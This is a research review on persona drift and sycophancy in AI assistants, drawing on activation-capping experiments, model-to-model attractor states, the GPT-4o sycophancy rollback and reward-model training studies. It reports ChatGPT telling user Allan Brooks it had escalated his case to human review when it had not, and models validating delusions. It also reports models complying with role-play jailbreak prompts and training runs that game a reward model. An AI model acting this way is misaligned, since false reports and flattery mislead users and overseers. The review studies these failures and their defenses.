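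When the researchers pushed Qwen's activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it stopped identifying itself as a language model and invented a human name and career. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Part of the axis probably comes from pretraining, because pushing pretrained models towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in religious terms.

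### Conversations that move the assistant

Lu and colleagues then tracked the models' positions through simulated conversations of up to 15 exchanges. They ran 100 in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. Another language model played a user with a short backstory and a topic, and the assistant had no system prompt. They repeated the experiment with three different models as the user.

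With all three simulated users, all three assistants moved only slightly in coding and writing conversations but drifted far towards the other end of the axis in therapy-like and philosophical ones. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the assistants near their default. They moved away from it when users disclosed something painful, asked for writing in a particular voice, or pressed them to describe their own experience.

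The wedding conversation contains both kinds of request. Cutting the childhood story at turn 9 is an edit, which should keep the assistant near its usual position. The man's account of the quarrel at turn 11 is a personal disclosure, which might move the assistant away from that position.

A position far from the assistant end is a risk factor for harm, but it isn't harmful in itself. The researchers had Qwen take on roles at different distances from its default and then asked it harmful questions. Distance correlated moderately with harmful replies (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful replies more often. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful.

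### Whether drift accumulates

In therapy-like conversations, the model appears, on average, to drift a little further with each turn. To see what determined its position on the axis, Lu and colleagues embedded 15,000 user messages and used each embedding to predict the position of the model's next reply. The latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

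The results fit better with a model that responds mainly to the latest message than with one that each emotional message pushes a step further. If the pushes accumulated, the latest message should predict the size of each step well. If the model responds mainly to the latest message, the curve declines because the user's messages become more intimate or philosophical, and a coding question would bring the model most of the way back.

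The low figure for movement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it could arise even if position depended only on the latest message. Movement would then equal the effect of that message minus the effect of the previous one, and a prediction based only on the latest message would miss the second part. The high figure for position may also reflect the conversation's history, since a message about a painful memory usually follows similar messages. Separating the effect of the latest message from that of the history requires testing the same final message after different histories.

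Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested for persona drift in real coding sessions, some of them thousands of steps long. They copied a session at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as the model's favourite programming language. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. One Claude model disclaimed any preference after the filler but chose Python after the real session. A judge rated the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and for 17 of 23 models, scores after the two histories differed by at least 0.30 points.

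Session history therefore has an effect even when the final message stays the same, but a longer history did not increase it. Across 57 sessions, the difference was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Sessions in shuffled order and sessions on unrelated tasks had a similar effect, so the shift doesn't depend on a particular chain of events. Compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a session with a shorter version, made almost no difference across 169 cases.

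Lu and colleagues found that models stay close to their default during coding, but these results suggest that a model may still answer a personal question differently afterwards. The size of the difference is uncertain. One judge put the average across all sessions at 0.165 points, but five judges disagreed even about its direction. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues found a large shift in Claude Opus 5 (1.20 points), almost none in GPT-6 and an intermediate one in Claude Fable 5.1.

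A single reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back to assistant-like answers. The reminder included the statement that they have no aesthetic preferences, which more or less supplies the expected answer to a question about a favourite language. As with the student's symptoms, a correction worked best when it named what the judge was looking for. On tests of output format, a similar exchange that didn't mention the model's identity worked just as well.

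### Activation capping

A developer with access to the activations can also prevent the movement directly. In activation capping, the software checks the model's position on the Assistant Axis at each token and raises it if it falls below a threshold:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis at that layer scaled to length 1, and τ is the threshold. The inner product ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h on the axis.

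If v = (1, 0), τ = 5 and h = (3, 4), the position is 3 and min(3 − 5, 0) = −2. Subtracting −2 · (1, 0) from h gives (5, 4), so the position rises to the threshold and the second number stays the same. If h = (7, 4) instead, the minimum is 0 and h doesn't change. Ordinary steering would add the same amount in both cases, even though the assistant was already in its normal range in the second.

Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions in their collection of default and role-playing answers, which is close to the default assistant's average. Capping had a useful effect only when applied to several layers, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

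The researchers tested capping with 1,100 adversarial prompts that tell a model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the three models had complied with 65–88% of such prompts, so a 60% cut would still leave a rate of about 26–35%.

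The researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on these same tests, which tends to make the chosen setting look somewhat better than it would on new tests. A cap might make a wedding speech blander, since requests for a particular voice move the model along the axis, but the tests included no creative writing.

Capping also changed several longer conversations without adversarial prompts. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged its claims and no longer encouraged the delusion. In two other conversations, the uncapped models encouraged distressed users to withdraw, while the capped models suggested contact with other people. Because the user messages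 were fixed, these replays do not show how users would have responded to the improved replies.

All the activation results come from open models of moderate size, with 27 to 70 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. The leading commercial assistants are much larger and may represent their character differently. The users were simulated. People checked the transcripts for naturalness, but a real user might have objected or left, which would have changed the later messages that the drift depends on.

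### Debates between different models

When both sides of a conversation are language models, no person is there to change the subject. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models hold 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one side supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. The two sides were either copies of one model or different models. They converted every message into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the remaining differences reflected how the models talked more than the topic.

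Debates between copies of a model started in similar places but ended in different regions depending on the model. For every model, the distance to the nearest other region was greater than the typical spread within its own. The regions also appeared when neither side had a position to defend, so the debate roles alone did not cause them. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, by analogy with states that a physical system settles into. Each model tended to end up in its own region within twenty turns, but that is too few to show whether it would stay there.

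Pairing different models showed how far each one moved towards its partner. Let a be the point where model A ends when it talks to a copy of itself, b the same point for model B, and m the point where A ends when it talks to B. The pull towards the partner is

α = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

A value of 0 means A made no progress towards B's usual end point, and 1 means it went the whole way. If a = (0, 0), b = (4, 0) and m = (1, 3), then α = 4/16 = 0.25. Model A has moved a quarter of the way towards B, but also sideways by three quarters of the distance from a to b.

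The average pull was lowest for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.266, and highest for GPT-4.1 nano, at 0.665. GPT-4.1 nano's figure seems to come from debates with only one partner, the closely related GPT-4o mini, so it may not show how easily other companies' models would influence it. Sideways movement was about 0.73 to 0.89 for all the models. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between replies, since a random difference in a space of 384 dimensions will be almost perpendicular to any given line.

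The models' habits also changed depending on their partner. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more than when talking to copies of themselves. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and a small Gemini model made their partners more prone to flattery. Opinions followed no single pattern. Several models softened their assigned position, while Grok 4.1 kept an extreme one throughout.

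### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known case of models drifting together comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as telling them they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or silence. One transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times.

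Kyle Fish of Anthropic, who ran the first of these experiments, recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that every conversation seemed to follow a very similar pattern. The card calls the end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reports that it emerged without intentional training. The 90–100% figure refers to the early discussions of consciousness, although Ko and Geiping apply it to the whole progression. The card's only figure for the end state comes from automated tests in which the model had a task or role, where about 13% of interactions reached that state within 50 turns.

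Ko and Geiping mention a possible mechanism, proposed by the writer Scott Alexander, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm. If every message were 10% more intense than the last, the conversation would be about 17 times as intense after 30 turns. A person would normally interrupt this by asking for something else. Having no way to stop may also contribute. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically after the thanks and before the spiritual material.

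Later Claude models behave differently in the same kind of experiment. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on open-ended self-interactions. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of that section, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of seven Claude models. Consciousness was the most common main topic for Claude Opus 4 (about 35% of conversations) and Sonnet 4 (about 72%). For Opus 4.6 it was performativity, and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself, which Ko and Geiping also found models discussing in their debates.

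In conversations between copies of itself, Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty. *Section 7* of the same summary reports that 55% of these conversations ended in coherent but circular talk about the conversation itself, rather than in bliss or strings of emojis. Conversations between copies therefore still tend to converge, but what they converge on varies by model.

### Moving towards the default and away from it

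Assistants told to be sarcastic or cold drifted back towards their default persona, while uninstructed assistants drifted away from theirs. Both results make sense if three things influence a reply: the instructions at the start, the habits from training and the text of the conversation so far. The instructions are fixed, and their influence tends to decline as the conversation grows. How the assistant then behaves depends on the conversation. Ordinary requests for advice bring out the default persona, whereas a joyful partner made Llama 2 more joyful and a philosophical one moved Qwen away from its default. Fading instructions can't explain the drift in Lu and colleagues' conversations, because those assistants had no system prompt.

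In one of their case studies, an adversarial prompt instructed Qwen to play a criminal character, and its position on the axis immediately fell. Practical questions gradually brought it back into the normal range, and Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

The two lines of research also define the default differently. Lu and colleagues measured distance from a fixed range of activations, while Reani and colleagues compared each instructed reply with what the same model would have said at that point without the instructions. This second default can change during a conversation. The cold assistants moved toward it fastest in conversations about mental health, where D fell by 1.29 points, compared with 0.60 in entertainment. An assistant that becomes warmer with a distressed user could therefore be returning to its default by one measure while moving away from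 it by the other.

For the wedding conversation, this suggests that an instruction to be candid would influence the assistant less at turn 20 than at turn 2, and that repeating it just before the reply would help somewhat. Capping might keep the assistant from posing as the man's only confidant. Neither measure would necessarily stop it from telling him that he did nothing wrong, because an assistant can say that without leaving its default character.

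## Evidence from deployed assistants and their users

Simulated users can't come to regret an assistant's advice, so evidence about what happens to people who trust a reply has to come from products in ordinary use and experiments with human participants.

### Bing's long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft began a public test of a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing. GeekWire reported that a conversation with the chatbot left Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, too unsettled to sleep. Microsoft said problems tended to start in sessions of 15 or more questions, when Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies that didn't fit its intended tone. The company said one cause was that very long sessions can confuse the model.

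These remarks come from Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, which covered more than 169 countries. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days*, 71% of users gave the chatbot's answers a thumbs-up that week. Rare failures barely change an average like this. If long sessions supplied 2% of the ratings and users disliked every one of them, the overall figure would be only about 1.4 points lower than without them.

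Microsoft then limited conversations to six turns, counting a question and its answer as one turn, and added a counter showing users how many turns they had left. The company said it intended to raise the limit later. The limit would have ended the wedding conversation at turn 12 (counting each message separately), with the reply to the man's first mention of the quarrel.

Capping session length prevented the failure, but that doesn't establish that length caused it. Long sessions also differ from short ones in other ways, since someone who asks a search engine 15 questions in a row may be bored, lonely or trying to provoke it.

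### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, which had produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal,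 which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

This could happen even if every signal stayed the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.3 higher than an agreeable one, while the thumbs data score the agreeable reply 0.5 higher. The candid reply then scores 0.14 higher overall with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but 0.10 lower with equal weights. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, training at β = 10 lowers agreement to about 10% with the first set of weights and raises it to about 54% with the second. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights.

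The company's checks before the release mostly looked good:

- Its offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, raised no alarm, but none of those in the release process measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users (an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product), people seemed to like the new model.
- Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

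OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers. It chose the numbers, and later described this as the wrong call.

The trial was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI, in effect, used the public's judgments both to train the model and to test it. OpenAI evaluates such trials partly by thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

After monitoring the full release for two days, OpenAI decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat concerns about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the trial data are favourable.

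The episode shows that a markedly sycophantic model can pass a large company's offline tests and please its trial users. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results for versions with only one of the changes. OpenAI also said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

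### The Allan Brooks transcripts

The problem continued after OpenAI restored the old version. In May 2025, a ChatGPT user called Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in a conversation that convinced him the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, who had previously worked on safety at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They contain more than a million words.

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that ChatGPT told a user named Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to contact the National Security Agency. ChatGPT also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and treated signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die.

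When Brooks finally realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it was escalating the matter, and later said that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". Both claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. The first personal answer explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and the next advised him to give a thumbs-down to any incorrect or problematic reply. That might help with one bad reply, but it is hard to see which of the thousands of messages in a month-long conversation he should have marked. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcripts, so the company could have detected at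 least some of the trouble.

A single case like this can prove that something is possible and preserve details that an average would lose, such as the invented report to OpenAI. It can't show how common such conversations are, or whether Brooks would have formed similar beliefs with another assistant or with none. Luthra's simulations allow that kind of comparison, but they don't involve real users.

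### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common such conversations are by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The two lead researchers worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer.

The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which takes three forms. In reality distortion, a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In value judgment distortion, the user relies on the assistant for moral judgments. In action distortion, the user lets the assistant make decisions that should reflect the user's own values. Each form has four levels, from none to severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild reality distortion, and confirming a delusion is severe.

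To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model first discarded plainly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest, and further steps grouped similar conversations and summarised each group.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two forms were rarer. Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

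The 0.076% is a rough figure. More than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human grade, but the scale had only four levels, so "moderate" and "severe" counted as a match. Severe cases are also rare enough that small errors matter a great deal. If the model wrongly graded 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The first filter also lost about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which would make the rate too low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

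The differences between topics are probably more reliable, because they are so large. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one form. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone asking about a family quarrel. The wedding conversation would probably count as mild on this scale, since the man asks for one or two verdicts and has not made a habit of it.

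### How distortion grows during a conversation

Sharma and colleagues looked more closely at 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. Claude endorsed what the user already believed far more often than it invented false information, which was rare. It used words such as "CONFIRMED" or "you're absolutely right". The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, which neither the user nor the assistant could know.

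The distortion grew over the course of most of these conversations. Typically, a user voiced a suspicion, Claude endorsed it, and the user treated the endorsement as proof and built a larger claim on it. Some of this pattern could come from how the researchers chose the conversations. The sample included only conversations that reached at least a moderate level of distortion, which left out those in which Claude stopped the growth early. But the same selection applied to the other two forms of distortion, and most of those conversations stayed at a stable level. Users who wanted moral verdicts or ready-made messages usually kept making similar requests rather than more extreme ones.

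Some conversations also contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048%, the user had adopted a false belief, and many of these users had apparently acted on it, such as by ending relationships or sending hostile messages. In another 0.018%, the user had taken an action that did not reflect their own values. Several had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and then said "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking advice rarely returns to the same conversation to say so.

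### Thumbs ratings and the reply the user did not see

Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than others, which let Sharma and colleagues examine 563,612 ratings from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% were positive. For each of the three forms, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential, and this pattern held across topics.

The comparison does not account for changes over time. The share of positive ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to over 83% in the last months, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. If these conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, and users rated them the same as other conversations in the same month, their share of positive ratings would still be about 80.7%, or 0.9 points above the baseline. Comparing conversations within each month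 would remove this effect.

People who leave ratings aren't typical users. They may mainly rate conversations that went very well or very badly. Each rating also applies to the whole conversation, so it may reflect a useful answer at turn 4 more than a flattering one at turn 20.

A deeper problem is that each user saw only one version of each reply. To learn whether people prefer agreement, a developer needs to know how the same person would have rated a candid reply to the same message. The mathematical account of sycophancy depends on this difference in ratings between agreeing and correcting replies to one prompt, which ordinary ratings don't measure.

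Ratings can suggest a preference for agreement that users don't have, as an invented example shows. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 90% of replies about mild disputes and 70% of replies about bitter ones, whether or not the assistant agrees with them. If three quarters of the agreeable replies concern mild disputes and three quarters of the candid ones concern bitter disputes, the agreeable replies will get 85% positive ratings and the candid ones 75%. A developer would see a ten-point preference for agreement, although no user would have rated the other kind of reply differently.

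Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they lack these unseen replies. They conclude only that the ratings should have been lower if users had noticed this kind of distortion and disliked it. That seems right. Nothing in the ratings suggests that developers could learn about these conversations from a thumbs-down, however large the preference is.

### What a preference model rewards

When the researchers tested a preference model (another name for a reward model), they could produce the unseen replies themselves. The model had been part of Anthropic's work on making assistants helpful, honest and harmless, and was about as large as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

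The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a distorting reply. They kept the 360 that were most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and an automatic judge labeled which replies supported the distortion. Finally, they used best-of-N selection to test the effect of having the preference model choose from more replies.

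Selecting more strongly with the preference model left the rate of distorting replies almost unchanged. The model was therefore close to neutral on these prompts, although users' ratings might have suggested a clear preference for distortion. But if the base policy often gives such replies, training with this preference model would leave them about as common as before.

The examples also raise doubts about what the judge measured. In one, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to stop working and eat. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best. The preference model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that people would choose the first reply about 73% of the time. The judge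 classed that reply as disempowering, yet many people would consider it kind and sensible. Sharma and colleagues report that the judge sometimes classified replies with identical advice differently only because one included a phrase such as "you know best", and sometimes for no visible reason.

### Two weeks of a real user's context

Most tests of sycophancy begin with an empty conversation, but a regular user's assistant may have weeks of earlier messages or a stored summary of the person. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected this kind of context from 38 students at American colleges. The students took their everyday questions to a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. They asked an average of 90 questions each, and the typical conversation was about 34,000 tokens long.

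The researchers then put ten personal dilemmas to five models. They adapted the dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose cases where the forum had decided that the person did. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't hint at any fault. GPT-4o judged the replies and matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

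Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation, and with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student that a language model extracted from the conversation. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
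| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Gemini excused the user in about 75% of cases with a memory profile, up from 30% without one. A test without context would have ranked it the least sycophantic of the five models.

Knowledge about the user may not have caused the increase. The prompt that supplied the memory profile also told the model to personalise its reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the profile. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference. In three models, even unrelated conversations of the same length, with no personal details, raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points. Giving each model another student's profile with the same instruction would help separate the two explanations.

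The results were different for political explanations, where the students rated how closely a model's account of topics such as immigration or taxes matched their own views. Context alone had no significant effect, but when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved towards the student's views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

The study included only 38 students, all using one chatbot, so the exact percentages may not hold for other people. Commercial memory features may also work differently from the simple summaries used in the study. Llama 4 Scout sometimes produced gibberish when given a long context, and the researchers had to exclude 38% of the student conversations from its results.

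### Sycophantic advice in randomised experiments

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March 2026, measured how agreement affects users, which none of the studies above did. It first found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments, 2,405 American participants were then randomly assigned to sycophantic or non-sycophantic advice, a comparison that ratings of deployed assistants lack.

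In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read one reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial assistants do, while the other disapproved.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The written replies had larger effects, of 1.5 to 2 points for being right and 1.0 to 1.5 for repair. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 50% of those given sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

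People nevertheless preferred the advice that had this effect. In the live experiment, they rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Neither a warm tone nor being told that a person had written the reply changed the effect on their judgment. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be part of the explanation.

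The main limitation is that the experiments had no neutral condition, because, Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took neutral replies for approval. The difference of 1.04 points could therefore mean that sycophantic advice made people surer of themselves, that disapproving advice made them less sure, or some of both.

It is also uncertain whether the live participants ended up with a worse judgment of their conflicts. The imagined dilemmas came from cases where a crowd had found the person at fault, but nobody had judged the real conflicts. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous situations, so some of these participants may well have been right.

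### Comparing sycophantic advice with no advice

Later experiments with a different design had a more reassuring result. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that received no advice. The 1,500 participants made decisions in ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or dividing a sum with a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an ordinary model, some chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, and the rest decided alone.

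The ordinary model gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. If such sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour, the two sides should end up further apart. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that they would.

The researchers favour the explanation that even slanted advice contains useful information. People who know that an assistant tends to agree with them can discount its approval and still learn from the arguments it mentions. Convergence was greater when the model gave more opposing arguments and more objective facts, and among people who used AI at least weekly. Advice also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

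This conflicts less with the findings in Science than it seems to, because in both studies people who received more sycophantic advice stayed closer to their original position than people who received less. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic model weakened the convergence, although it did not push people further apart than no advice would have. The studies differ on whether today's assistants leave people worse off than no assistant, and only Conlon and Schwardmann measured that. But their tasks were mostly economic choices, where an assistant can supply useful facts, for example about a portfolio. In a family quarrel, it has only the user's version of events.

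### Whether people want more sycophancy

The two studies also seem to have conflicting results about what users like. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though this difference was only marginally significant.

A third experiment suggests how both results could be true. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an objective one and with two that were sycophantic to different degrees. On five-point scales, the ordinary version scored highest for both satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), while the objective version scored 3.76 and 3.73. The ordinary version did not differ significantly from either sycophantic one. People in these experiments disliked an assistant that withheld approval, but more approval than usual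 did not make them like it more.

If that is right, commercial pressure may keep assistants about as agreeable as they are now without making them steadily worse. Conlon and Schwardmann found some support for this when they sent their opening messages to 102 other models. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as their ordinary model, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. But a developer who wants to make an assistant more candid would probably see users' ratings fall.

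Warning users is unlikely to solve the problem, although *Who's in Charge?* recommends making people more aware of assistants' drawbacks and the experiments in Science lead to a similar proposal. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three kinds of label and found that they changed how people saw sycophantic AI but not how much it influenced them. On the separate question of how far advice changes what people do, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed behaviour when participants' choices had real rewards.

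### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

A person who gives a thumbs-up judges a reply before seeing its consequences. The man could sincerely approve of the reassurance at turn 20 and regret following it a month later, even if only his understanding of the facts had changed.

In *Who's in Charge?*, conversations with signs that a user had already acted against their own values received far fewer positive ratings than average, while those that only had the potential for this received more. The signs often included a statement of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising. Still, the ratings suggest that users can approve of a kind of advice before they act on it and disapprove of the same kind afterwards.

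Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI's trial compared two versions of its model, but it still measured how much people liked the replies at the time. The experiments in Science measured participants' intentions straight after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks while they discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or with none. People generally preferred to discuss such matters with friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early, lasted all three weeks, and was linked to feeling understood but not to feeling more certain. Users could therefore be satisfied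 with every conversation and still turn to their friends less often.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Surveying users again after a few weeks would catch advice they had come to regret, but not advice that had misled them without their noticing. In *Who's in Charge?*, most users who had acted on a false belief still held it, and conversations in which users had adopted a false belief received more positive ratings than average. Ratings and later surveys also leave out the other people involved, such as the man's brother, who might object most strongly to the reply at turn 20.

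## Training experiments: longer horizons and other rewards

OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o's training at once, so outsiders can't tell which change made the model flatter its users. Researchers can separate such causes by training copies of one model, varying a single part of the training, such as the reward, and comparing how the copies behave. Most of these experiments use fairly small open models, and other models usually simulate the users and judge the results.

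### Two hundred steps on a reward model

In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues reported training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, using only a reward model's scores as the reward. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 replies to each of 32 prompts, and training made a reply more likely if it scored above the average of the 16. They ran separate experiments for counselling and short stories. The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model from people's preferences between stories.

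They also tested the model on benchmarks not used in training. In the counselling benchmark, one language model plays the patient for ten turns and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6. In the writing benchmark, a judge model scores stories on 22 criteria for a total out of 100.

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best | Stories, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
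| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used only the reward model, the training score kept rising while both benchmark scores peaked and then fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also spread to the reasoning the model writes before its answer, which the reward model never scores. The share of this reasoning that named the forum that supplied the story prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

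Some replies were poor even on their own. One client said that meeting their wife after her dental appointment and having ice cream had made them smile. The model asked what she had been like "on that first date", then offered a choice of other topics.

Starting one reply with "Okay" does no harm, and a psychologist could prefer that reply without wanting 60% of replies to start that way. The reward model scores each reply separately, so the repetition can spread without lowering the score.

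### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, subtracts points for bad habits as they emerge. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for flaws that the reward model seems to reward. If it finds a new flaw in replies to at least two prompts, it adds a short description to a list of penalties. A smaller judge model checks every reply against the list, and the reward becomes

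r_total = r − 0.5 × (number of listed penalties that apply to the reply)

Suppose a reply with three stacked questions scores 1.2 and a plainer one scores 0.9. One penalty lowers the first score to 0.7, so training favours the plainer reply. The agreement penalty works similarly, but it targets a single fault that the developer knows in advance.

Timing matters because training compares each reply with its group's average. If all 16 replies in a group share a fault, the penalty lowers their scores equally and has no effect. If replies were independent, all 16 would share the fault in about one group in 3,500 when 60% of replies had it, and in 85% of groups when 99% had it. A habit as common as "galactic" would therefore be hard to remove late in training.

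The penalties found during the counselling run covered 20 habits, including stacked questions, menus of options, and dashes between nearly every clause. Without penalties, the final model's replies showed more than four of these habits on average, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. Dynalize's benchmark scores also stayed close to their peak. But stopping the run without penalties at its best checkpoint would have given a score of 3.69, closing most of the 0.43-point gap at step 200.

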